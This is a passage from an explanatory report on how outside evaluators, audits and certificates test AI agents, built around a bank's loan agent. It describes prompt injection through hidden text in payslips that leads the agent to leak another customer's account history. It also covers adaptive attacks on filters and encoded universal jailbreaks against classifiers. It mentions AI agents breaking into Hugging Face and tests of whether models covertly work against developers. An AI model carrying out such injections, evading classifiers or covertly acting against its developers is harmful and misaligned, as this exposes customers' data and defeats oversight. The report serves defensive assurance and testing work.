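The proposal covers whole companies because testing only one part can mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging overall risk from a component tested in isolation. Judging the loan agent by its model alone would be the same error on a smaller scale.

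Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, non-profit or specialist groups that evaluate frontier models and would get more work if developers adopted the scheme. But the paper also acknowledges the limits of its own field, stating that even the best current audits reach only the bottom level and that nobody can yet offer the top two.

### Assessors inside the developer

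Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model may do harm while the company uses it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that tests of the final version could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

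Access had begun to widen earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw written reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could publish.

In October, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions of sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

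METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR discloses in the report that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

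METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about it. Even with deep access, METR remained uncertain. Its best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

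OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and set its own priorities within that run.
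- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work looks like supplementation in the Forum's sense, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. The other three are closer to independent checks. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published detailed terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

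| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, training checkpoints, data and monitoring records | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
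| Other limits on publication | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor can disclose about limits | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce's complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is useful because Transluce can't publish its results about internal models, which are the hardest for outsiders to check. The public may eventually be able to test a model once it is released, but has no way to query one that stays inside the company.

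Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz argues that the programme therefore falls short of a pledge that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Their criticism about the pledge is fair, but a narrow assessment with published limits can still be more informative than a broad one with undisclosed limits. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

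Publication can also be delayed for a legitimate reason, which is to give the developer time to fix what the assessors found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for this. Security researchers usually give software companies a similar period, so that attackers do not learn of a flaw before users have a fix. An engagement document should limit the delay to a set number of days, because a delay that lasts until the flaw is fixed could continue indefinitely.

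A bank will not be able to place testers in a model company's offices, but it can copy some of these terms. It could require the vendor to let its testers report what they asked for and what the vendor refused. This would harm the vendor only if it refused something important.

Testers also need the skills to use the access they are given. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued at a conference in October that assessors need expertise suited to the system. She added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's parameters.

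### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that every attempt against the loan agent has the same chance, p, of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. If all 300 attempts in a test fail, solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1%. The rule of three is a shortcut that gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by n.

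If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
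| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To be confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, a bank would therefore need about 30,000 test attempts without a success. A program might run that many overnight. A human tester who needs 20 minutes per attempt would take 100 hours to make 300. If one of those 300 succeeds, the bank has a fault to fix, and the upper bound on the success rate per attempt rises to about 1.6%.

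Small trials easily miss rare behaviour. In AISI's July test, about 8% of the runs went wrong. If every run had carried that risk, a trial of ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing nothing unusual. The risk surely differed between the models involved, so even a larger trial could have found nothing if it had used only the safer ones.

### Related scenarios and adaptive attackers

The calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten forged payslips, each in 30 different wordings. If all the versions of a payslip succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten independent trials, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

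Most cases fall in between. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 30 versions of each payslip and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 attempts count as about 77 independent attempts, and the upper bound is just under 4%. The tester cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same, so the figure has to come from earlier tests or a cautious guess. A report should at least state how many different scenarios and attack ideas the attempts covered.

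Adaptive attackers cause a different problem because their chance of success changes as they learn. Suppose a tester sends 300 standard attacks, each with a 0.1% chance of working. There is a 74% chance that they all fail, in which case the tester would report an upper bound of 1% per attack. A real attacker starts with the same 0.1% chance but learns after 50 attempts which phrases the filter ignores, which raises the chance to 5%. Over 100 attempts, this attacker has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once, far above the 63% implied by the bound. The bound was correct for the standard attacks but did not apply to an attacker who learns. Nasr and colleagues found much wider gaps in practice.

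One remedy is to count whole campaigns instead of single attempts. The bank could run 30 campaigns, each by an attacker who starts afresh and may adapt over 100 attempts. If all 30 fail, the upper bound on the attackers' success rate is 9.5% per campaign. That matches the figure for 3,000 clean attempts in the table, but it requires only the campaigns to be independent, not the attempts within them. Thirty runs of one attack program with the same starting ideas would therefore be weaker evidence. The bound applies only to attackers about as good as the ones the bank used.

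The bank can also limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If each applicant can upload only five documents, a fraudster with a 1% chance of success per upload has about a 5% chance overall. The testers should then check whether the same person can apply again under another name.

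## What audit reports and certificates for AI cover

When a bank asks about security, the vendor will usually send documents from outside assessors. These may save the bank some testing, but most of the assessors examined safeguards and records, which they could do without sending the agent a payslip designed to manipulate it.

### SOC 2 reports

The SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is probably the most familiar of these documents. A licensed accountant examines the vendor's controls and gives an opinion on whether they meet the criteria of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add the others. Each criterion describes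 a result, such as only authorised people being able to get into the system, and the vendor decides how to achieve it. Two vendors with clean reports can therefore have very different safeguards.

As Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains, a Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, while a Type II report covers whether they operated effectively. Type I applies to a single date and Type II to a period, often six to twelve months.

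Suppose the vendor requires a second engineer to approve every change to the loan agent's standing instructions. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the software enforces it. For a Type II report, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 400 changes and look for the approvals. If all 25 have one, that is fairly good evidence that the vendor followed the rule, although a vendor that skipped approval for 44 of the 400 changes would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Neither audit shows whether an approved change made the agent easier to manipulate.

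The vendor's management writes a description of the system, and the auditor's opinion covers only what that description includes. A vendor that began by selling document storage may have a clean report on the storage product and none on the agent. The accounting firm KPMG says a company's use of AI may affect the system description in a SOC report, as well as risk assessment and the skills the audit team needs. The bank should check that the description includes the agent, the model behind it and the tools it can use.

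Vendors can also leave their subcontractors out of the audit. Under the "carve-out" method, which most vendors use, the description names the services a subcontractor provides but excludes its controls, so the auditor does not examine them. The report lists the controls that the vendor assumes the subcontractor has. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the subcontractor's controls too. This requires the subcontractor's cooperation, which a large model company has little reason to give for one small customer.

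The loan agent's vendor would probably carve the model company and the cloud host out of its report. The auditor would still check how the vendor supervises them, for example whether it reads their SOC 2 reports every year. The bank can ask for those reports too, but they would mostly add evidence about controls, not about how the model behaves under attack. The vendor's report also lists controls that customers are supposed to operate. If one of these is closing the accounts of departing loan officers and the bank doesn't do it, the auditor's conclusion about access may not hold at the bank.

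SOC 2 does not require anyone to attack the AI system. If the vendor includes red teaming among its controls, the auditor may confirm that the exercises took place and that someone followed up on the findings, without judging the quality of the attacks. State of AI, an online wiki, quotes guidance from the audit firm Linford & Co that auditors can give reasonable assurance (high but not absolute confidence) on the controls around an AI system but not on its output.

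### The 2026 drafts

The AICPA has proposed that SOC 2 cover several attacks on AI. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that an October draft would reorganise the criteria, merge those that overlap and add requirements in areas needing more attention. It would also add "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, AI governance, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, and automated decisions. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors could adopt them earlier.

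A point of focus is a consideration that helps a company and its auditor interpret a criterion. It is not a required test, though a buyer could easily mistake it for one. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stressed, after an earlier revision, that the points are not criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* adds that a company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criteria. Penetration testing already appears in a point of focus as one of several ways for management to check its controls, and a vendor can get a clean report without it.

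If the final version keeps the point about prompt manipulation, the vendor might install a filter for hostile instructions, log what the filter blocks and review the log every month. An auditor could confirm that the filter ran all year, inspect a few of the reviews, and conclude that the vendor meets the criterion without anyone checking whether an adaptive attacker could get past the filter. Such attackers beat most of the published filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

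The new points should still help buyers, because an auditor who works through them is likely to ask the vendor about prompt manipulation and data poisoning. The draft also goes further than the 2022 revision, which changed the points of focus but not the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). But if a vendor adopts the new criteria only at the deadline and then has a full year examined, buyers might not get its first report under them until early 2029.

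In the meantime, a vendor can include AI controls in a report under the current criteria. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* suggests keeping traceable records of model changes, logging errors in the model's outputs, and monitoring for bias, declining accuracy and corrupt training data. A bank with enough purchasing power could require some of these controls in its contract.

In November, the AICPA also proposed changing its criteria for system descriptions, which govern what a vendor must disclose about its system, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). A rule that vendors must name their models, versions and tools would probably be more useful to a buyer of AI than another list of risks, because the buyer could see at once whether the report covers the product on sale.

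Some vendors offer a SOC 3 report instead of a SOC 2 report. It covers the same subjects but is written for the general public and leaves out the auditor's detailed tests and results, so the bank should ask for the SOC 2 report.

### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from a certification body that has audited an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to handle AI risks. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* explains why Schellman, an assessment firm, sought accreditation to issue these certificates. Accreditation means that a separate body has checked the certifier's competence. Buyers should look for it because unaccredited firms can also issue certificates.

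The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It then assesses the risks, including possible effects on people outside the organisation, and selects controls. A "statement of applicability" records which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The auditors read these documents, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures.

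The standard requires an organisation to define how it will verify its AI systems, but not to achieve any particular result. Two certified vendors could each follow a written procedure and keep records, while one attacks every release with an adaptive program and the other replays the same 50 prompts once a year. A good auditor might question the second vendor's procedure, but could not fail the vendor for exceeding a maximum attack success rate, because the standard doesn't set one.

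The certificate has some value for the bank. If a loan officer discovers that the agent was manipulated through a payslip, a certified vendor should have someone responsible for handling the report and a process for preventing a repeat. That is useful because the bank may depend on the vendor for years, and most of the faults that will matter in that time are probably still unknown.

The bank should also read the scope printed on the certificate. Certification is also open to organisations that only use AI, so a vendor's certificate might cover the chatbot in its own personnel department and not the agent it sells.

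### HITRUST and STAR for AI

HITRUST, a US organisation whose security certificates are common in health care, offers a certificate for deployed AI systems that covers 44 AI-specific controls. A HITRUST-authorised outside assessor examines the vendor, and HITRUST checks quality centrally and issues the certificate. HITRUST considers ISO/IEC 42001 focused on governance, whereas its own assessment prescribes security measures and links them to specific threats.

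Prescribed measures make vendors easier to compare, since a certified vendor has less freedom to set its own security standard. But a vendor can have a required safeguard that works poorly. HITRUST promises "independent testing", which in an assessment of controls can mean inspecting settings and records. A buyer concerned about prompt injection should therefore ask whether the assessor attacked the AI system and, if so, what happened.

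HITRUST also advertises that 99.62% of the environments it has certified are free of breaches. This figure covers HITRUST certification in general, not just AI systems, and it comes without a comparison to similar companies that have no certificate. If 99.5% of those companies had also avoided a breach, the certificate would have made little difference. Even if fewer had, the reason might be that more careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate.

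The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, runs a public register called STAR, in which companies document their security controls. The AI part, STAR for AI, uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of safeguards. Some entries are based on a company's own answers to a questionnaire and others on an outside assessment, so a buyer should check which kind an entry is. The register also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that listed companies could add a mark for AIUC-1, a newer certificate for AI agents.

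A STAR entry is useful for finding evidence but often adds none. A vendor that shows the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a STAR entry based on that certificate has passed only one assessment.

### Penetration testers' letters and agreed-upon procedures

Penetration testers usually write a detailed report for the vendor and a one- or two-page letter that the vendor can show to customers. The letter typically gives the dates, the application tested and the number of findings at each severity level. It may also list which findings the vendor has fixed. There is no general standard for the letter's contents, so one firm's letter may be far more informative than another's.

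The letter reports an actual attack, unlike an auditor's opinion on controls, but the testers may not have attacked the AI. A tester with two weeks for a web application may concentrate on logins, file uploads and permissions, and treat the agent as another text box. The statement "no open critical findings" could then be accurate even though nobody had tried a prompt injection. The bank should check whether the scope includes the model and its tools, and ask how many injections the testers tried and whether they adapted their attacks.

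Even a conventional penetration test is relevant to the agent, because it might reveal that the account lookup accepts any customer's number. Fixing that flaw would limit the harm from a successful injection.

An accountant can also report on specific tests of an AI system. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the accountant agree on the exact steps, and the accountant reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. This format would suit attack tests well. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* promotes these reports, arguing that SOC reports focus on IT controls and were never meant to validate an AI system's accuracy or check it for bias. Sensiba sells this service, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of SOC reports.

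The bank and the vendor could, for example, agree that the accountant's team will submit 300 hostile payslips, based on 30 different ideas, and count how often the agent records the wrong income. The bank could interpret that number, but it would depend heavily on who chose the payslips. If the vendor chose old attacks that its filter already blocked, the accountant would accurately report an attack success rate of zero.

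The accounting profession is still working out what else it can offer. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expects engagements about how a system functions to be more likely at developers, while those at deployers may focus more on governance. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" before an examination, in which the vendor helps determine the criteria by considering which risks it wants to address. That flexibility is useful in a young field, but it means that two documents with the same title may be based on very different tests.

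### What AIUC-1 requires

The AIUC-1 certification comes closest to combining an audit with an attack test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The controls correspond to threats in MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents.

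*What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, summarises the requirements, several of which fit the loan agent well. The vendor must limit the agent to data relevant to its task, prevent one customer's data from reaching another, and stop the agent from acting beyond its authority. It must also run a programme of adversarial testing that includes prompt injection, and monitor for such attacks while the agent is in use.

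Outside evaluators must test the system at least every three months for harmful outputs, answers outside its intended subject, invented facts and unauthorised use of tools. CompliancePoint lists prompt-injection testing separately, as a programme that the certified company sets up. An outside test of the agent's tools would probably include injections, since they are an obvious way to make an agent misuse a tool, but the bank should ask specifically for the injection results.

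The vendor chooses an AIUC-accredited auditor to examine the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), which became the first accredited auditor in February. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists the other auditors as Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind.

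*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, gives an example of how evidence about controls and evidence from testing fit together. In the example, an agent might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The evidence about controls consists of the settings that restrict which tools the agent may use, the limits on transactions, and the records of what the agent did. Separately, a tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. Together, these are better evidence than either alone, because the settings might not work and a short attack might miss a tool that nobody had restricted.

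Testing an agent in many scenarios is less thorough than it sounds if many of them are variants of the same few attacks. A buyer should ask how many distinct attacks the scenarios contain, whether the testers adapted to the agent's defences, and what the success rate was in each scenario.

Zeltser advises buyers to check what testing was done for the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy controls in these areas. In CompliancePoint's summary, for instance, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks.

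### Which agent the certificate covers

AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent. Zeltser points out that vendors can therefore choose which products to put forward and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor and the auditor also work through a questionnaire that determines which controls apply. CompliancePoint notes that an internal agent with little access to data has to meet fewer requirements than a customer-facing one that handles sensitive information. This is sensible, but a certificate for a simpler version of the loan agent may rest on fewer controls than the bank's version needs.

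Company announcements are often vague about what a certificate covers. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, said it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1 certification. A customer would still need to know which of the platform's agents, models and tools were assessed. CFO Dive describes a KPMG certificate with a clearer scope. It covers a single agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews the firm's professionals by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it did not give immunity from risk.

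AIUC states in its submission that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a bank has configured and controlled a particular use properly, and that an assessment of the underlying model cannot show this either. It recommends that a bank's evidence cover the versions of all components, permissions, test methods and results, fixes and remaining risks. So even with an AIUC-1 certificate, the loan agent needs a test with the bank's own permissions and rules.

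### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certification makes possible. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser also compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. Agencies that gave harsh ratings risked losing customers, and ratings became inflated.

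Vendors also choose and pay their SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. But the AICPA writes the SOC 2 criteria while accounting firms perform the examinations, and independent accreditation bodies check the firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1 has no comparable outside body, so its standing as a standard depends on AIUC's own authority.

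AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives the company a reason to be strict, because it would lose money if agents it certified caused losses. The argument is reasonable, and credit rating agencies had no comparable stake. An insurer also learns from claims, which could help it design better tests.

The strength of the incentive depends on the policies. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a certificate and insures the agent for up to $1 million. Certifying a weak agent would cost AIUC money on average only if the weakness raised the chance of a full payout by more than five percentage points. If the vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC risks only its reputation. The insurance also may not cover every kind of harm, and an applicant who loses a loan because of a manipulated assessment may never find out and so never make a claim.

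In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC itself, because if it runs the technical tests for every certified agent and those tests miss a class of attack, all the certificates will have the same gap.

After obtaining a certificate under AIUC-1, KPMG announced that it would join a consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance contributed to AIUC-1 and now displays its mark. Their participation may well improve the standard's content, but it doesn't provide an independent check on whether AIUC applies the standard strictly. AIUC could provide a better check by publishing how many applicants fail or by letting another laboratory repeat some of its tests.

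On 19 October, Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and AIUC were launching a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to the Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The certification is still in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine.

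A combined report could spare buyers having to reconcile two documents that cover different systems or periods. It could also lead some readers to assume that the accountant vouches for the attack results. The bank should check which conclusions the accountant has signed and which come from AIUC. The joint offering will leave the conflict of interest in place unless the final terms give the technical testing to someone else.

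### Evidence about model inversion and prompt injection

AIUC-1 names prompt injection, and the SOC 2 draft includes it as "prompt manipulation". Model inversion is harder to find. CompliancePoint's summary of AIUC-1 does not name it, but some requirements are related, such as preventing leaks of personal data through outputs, limiting the detail in outputs, and blocking attempts to probe the system. A vendor might meet these requirements by hiding confidence scores, which on its own would be weak evidence of resistance to inversion because attackers can adapt to such defences. A bank that buys a face-recognition system should therefore ask for a separate inversion test, even if the vendor holds every document in the table below.

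| Document | Who issues it | Did anyone attack the AI system? | What it proves about model inversion | What it proves about prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Licensed accountant | Not required | At most, that a related safeguard was suitably designed on one date | The same |
| SOC 2 Type II | Licensed accountant | Not required | At most, that a related safeguard, such as restricted access to training data, operated over a period | At most, that a filter or approval step operated over a period |
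| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | Not required | That the vendor has a process for managing AI risks, which may or may not cover inversion | The same, for injection |
| HITRUST AI security certificate | HITRUST, after an outside assessment | Buyer should ask | At most, that related safeguards are in place | At most, that related safeguards are in place |
| STAR for AI entry | Cloud Security Alliance's register | Depends on the underlying assessment | No more than the underlying assessment | No more than the underlying assessment |
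| Penetration tester's letter | Testing firm | Yes, if the scope includes the AI | Usually nothing | What the testers found, if they tried injections |
| Agreed-upon procedures report | Licensed accountant | Only if the agreed steps include attacks | The result of the agreed test, if there was one | The result of the agreed test, if there was one |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | Yes, AIUC runs adversarial tests | At most, that safeguards against data leaks are in place | That the vendor has a testing programme and safeguards, and that the certified version passed AIUC's tests |

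## How to show that a finding has been fixed

A vendor may mark a finding as "closed" because the attack no longer works, because a filter now blocks only the file that the testers submitted, or because a manager has accepted the risk. The bank can tell which is true only from the records that the vendor keeps at each step.

### One finding, from report to closure

Suppose that on 10 November a tester submits a payslip with hidden text, and the loan agent emails the tester the account history of another invented customer. The tester reports the date, the agent's version, the file and the email.

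The vendor then has to reproduce the fault. The agent doesn't respond the same way every time, so the vendor submits the file 40 times, and the attack works 12 times (30%). The vendor will need this figure later to show how much the fix helped.

Next, somebody rates the severity of the finding, and the first rating can be wrong. In July 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. They found two flaws that they initially thought were useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The record should therefore include the reasons for a rating and any later changes to it.

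The finding also needs an owner who can change the faulty part. Here the bank controls the agent's permissions, and on the same day it requires a loan officer to approve every outgoing email. The vendor owns the software, and on 18 November it releases a version in which the agent can open only the current applicant's account and the file converter removes text that a loan officer could not see. The record should link the finding to that version number, because the fix protects the bank only once the bank is running that version.

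The bank should also search past applications for hidden text, in case a real applicant has already tried the attack. A June 2026 directive from CISA (2026) similarly requires US federal agencies to check for earlier break-ins in certain cases.

Some risk usually remains after a fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. Suppose the retest at the bank produces no more leaked account histories, but the agent still records a wrong income in 6 of 300 new attempts. A named manager can accept this risk until a set date because loan officers compare the income with bank statements.

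| Step | Record it should leave | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Date, version, input, result | The tester's own copy |
| Reproduction | Attempts, successes and logs | The success rate, if the old version is still available |
| Severity | Rating, scale, reasons, later changes | Whether the reasons fit the scale |
| Owner and deadline | Name, due date, any extensions | Whether the deadline moved |
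| Change | What changed, who approved it, version number | Whether the customer runs that version |
| Retest | Tester, attacks tried, results | The tester's signed statement, or a new test |
| Regression check | Results for old attacks and ordinary tasks | The results, or a re-run of the same set |
| Acceptance | Remaining risk, reasons, manager, review date | Whether the acceptance has expired |

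The vendor's own staff write most of these records, so a complete set mainly proves that the vendor followed a process. The retest is the best evidence that the fix works, especially if an outsider ran it.

### Why AI findings are harder to close

If the account lookup accepts any customer's number, a programmer can add a check that the number belongs to the current applicant. A correct check works for every number, however the attacker words the request. But no single line of code makes a language model follow an instruction hidden in a payslip, and training the model to ignore that instruction may leave it open to the same instruction in other words.

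FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, distinguishes remediation from mitigation. In its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), remediation eliminates a vulnerability entirely, while mitigation reduces its risk or impact, so even a fully mitigated vulnerability still exists. By these definitions, most changes to a model's training or filters are probably mitigations, but the new limit on the account lookup could remediate the data leak.

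Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both narrow and broad repairs. Government testers found that certain false annotations could get a request past Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks, and Anthropic patched the weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, by encoding the exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. A vendor could list either kind of repair as "fixed", so a buyer would want to know which one it had made.

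A repaired fault can also come back. Retraining changes many of a model's behaviours at once, and Liu and colleagues' experiments with books showed that fine-tuning can undo protection that had seemed to work. The vendor should therefore keep every successful attack and retry it on later versions.

### What a retest should include

The tester should first repeat the original attack enough times that an unbroken run of failed attempts would be unlikely without a fix. If the payslip still worked 30% of the time, 40 failures in a row would be almost impossible. But if an attack worked only 2% of the time before the fix, 40 failures in a row would happen about 45% of the time even if the vendor had changed nothing (0.98⁴⁰). It would take about 150 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

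The tester should then try variants of the attack that the vendor has not seen. These could use different wording, put the instruction in a different part of the file, or pursue a different goal, such as changing the applicant's income. Retesting with only the old attacks can give a misleading result, as it did in Wallace and colleagues' tests of GPT-5.6. The report should count results separately for each attack idea. If all six wrong incomes at the bank came from the same idea, the vendor has another specific fault to fix.

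The original tester should take part in the retest where possible, because they know which near misses to pursue and have less reason than the vendor to declare the finding fixed. A second tester can help if the first keeps trying the same kind of attack.

Finally, the retest should measure how often the repaired system refuses legitimate requests. Suppose the vendor adds a filter that raises the share of genuine payslips the agent rejects from 1% to 4%. If the bank receives 100,000 payslips a year and 100 contain attacks, the filter delays about 3,000 more honest applicants to stop at most 100 attacks. That may be worthwhile if each attack could expose an account, but the bank can't judge this from the attack results alone. The tester should run the same genuine payslips before and after the change, including unusual ones, such as those in other languages or with handwritten notes.

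### Repairs made public in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent could, under certain circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of CAISI's report. Its account gives an attack success rate only from before the fix, so it shows the quick response more clearly than how well the fix held up.

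OpenAI's work with the UK's AISI on safeguards against biological misuse is better evidence of a repair. From May 2025, AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, its policy enforcement, and the training of its classifiers. The two teams met about once a week until after GPT-5's release in August.

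According to the same account, AISI could still find universal attacks that evaded the full moderation system at the end of testing, but these required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing the attack, so the remaining protection depends partly on OpenAI acting on the warnings.

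Anthropic also gave testers from both governments several versions of its safeguard classifiers, and they found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. The account describes the types of fault and repair but gives no success rates before and after each change, so a reader cannot tell how much each repair helped.

These accounts come from the companies, but the testers' organisations endorsed them in general terms. NIST (2025) referred to "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work, and the UK AI Security Institute directed readers to the companies' posts. These endorsements help confirm that the work led to repairs, but they don't verify each one.

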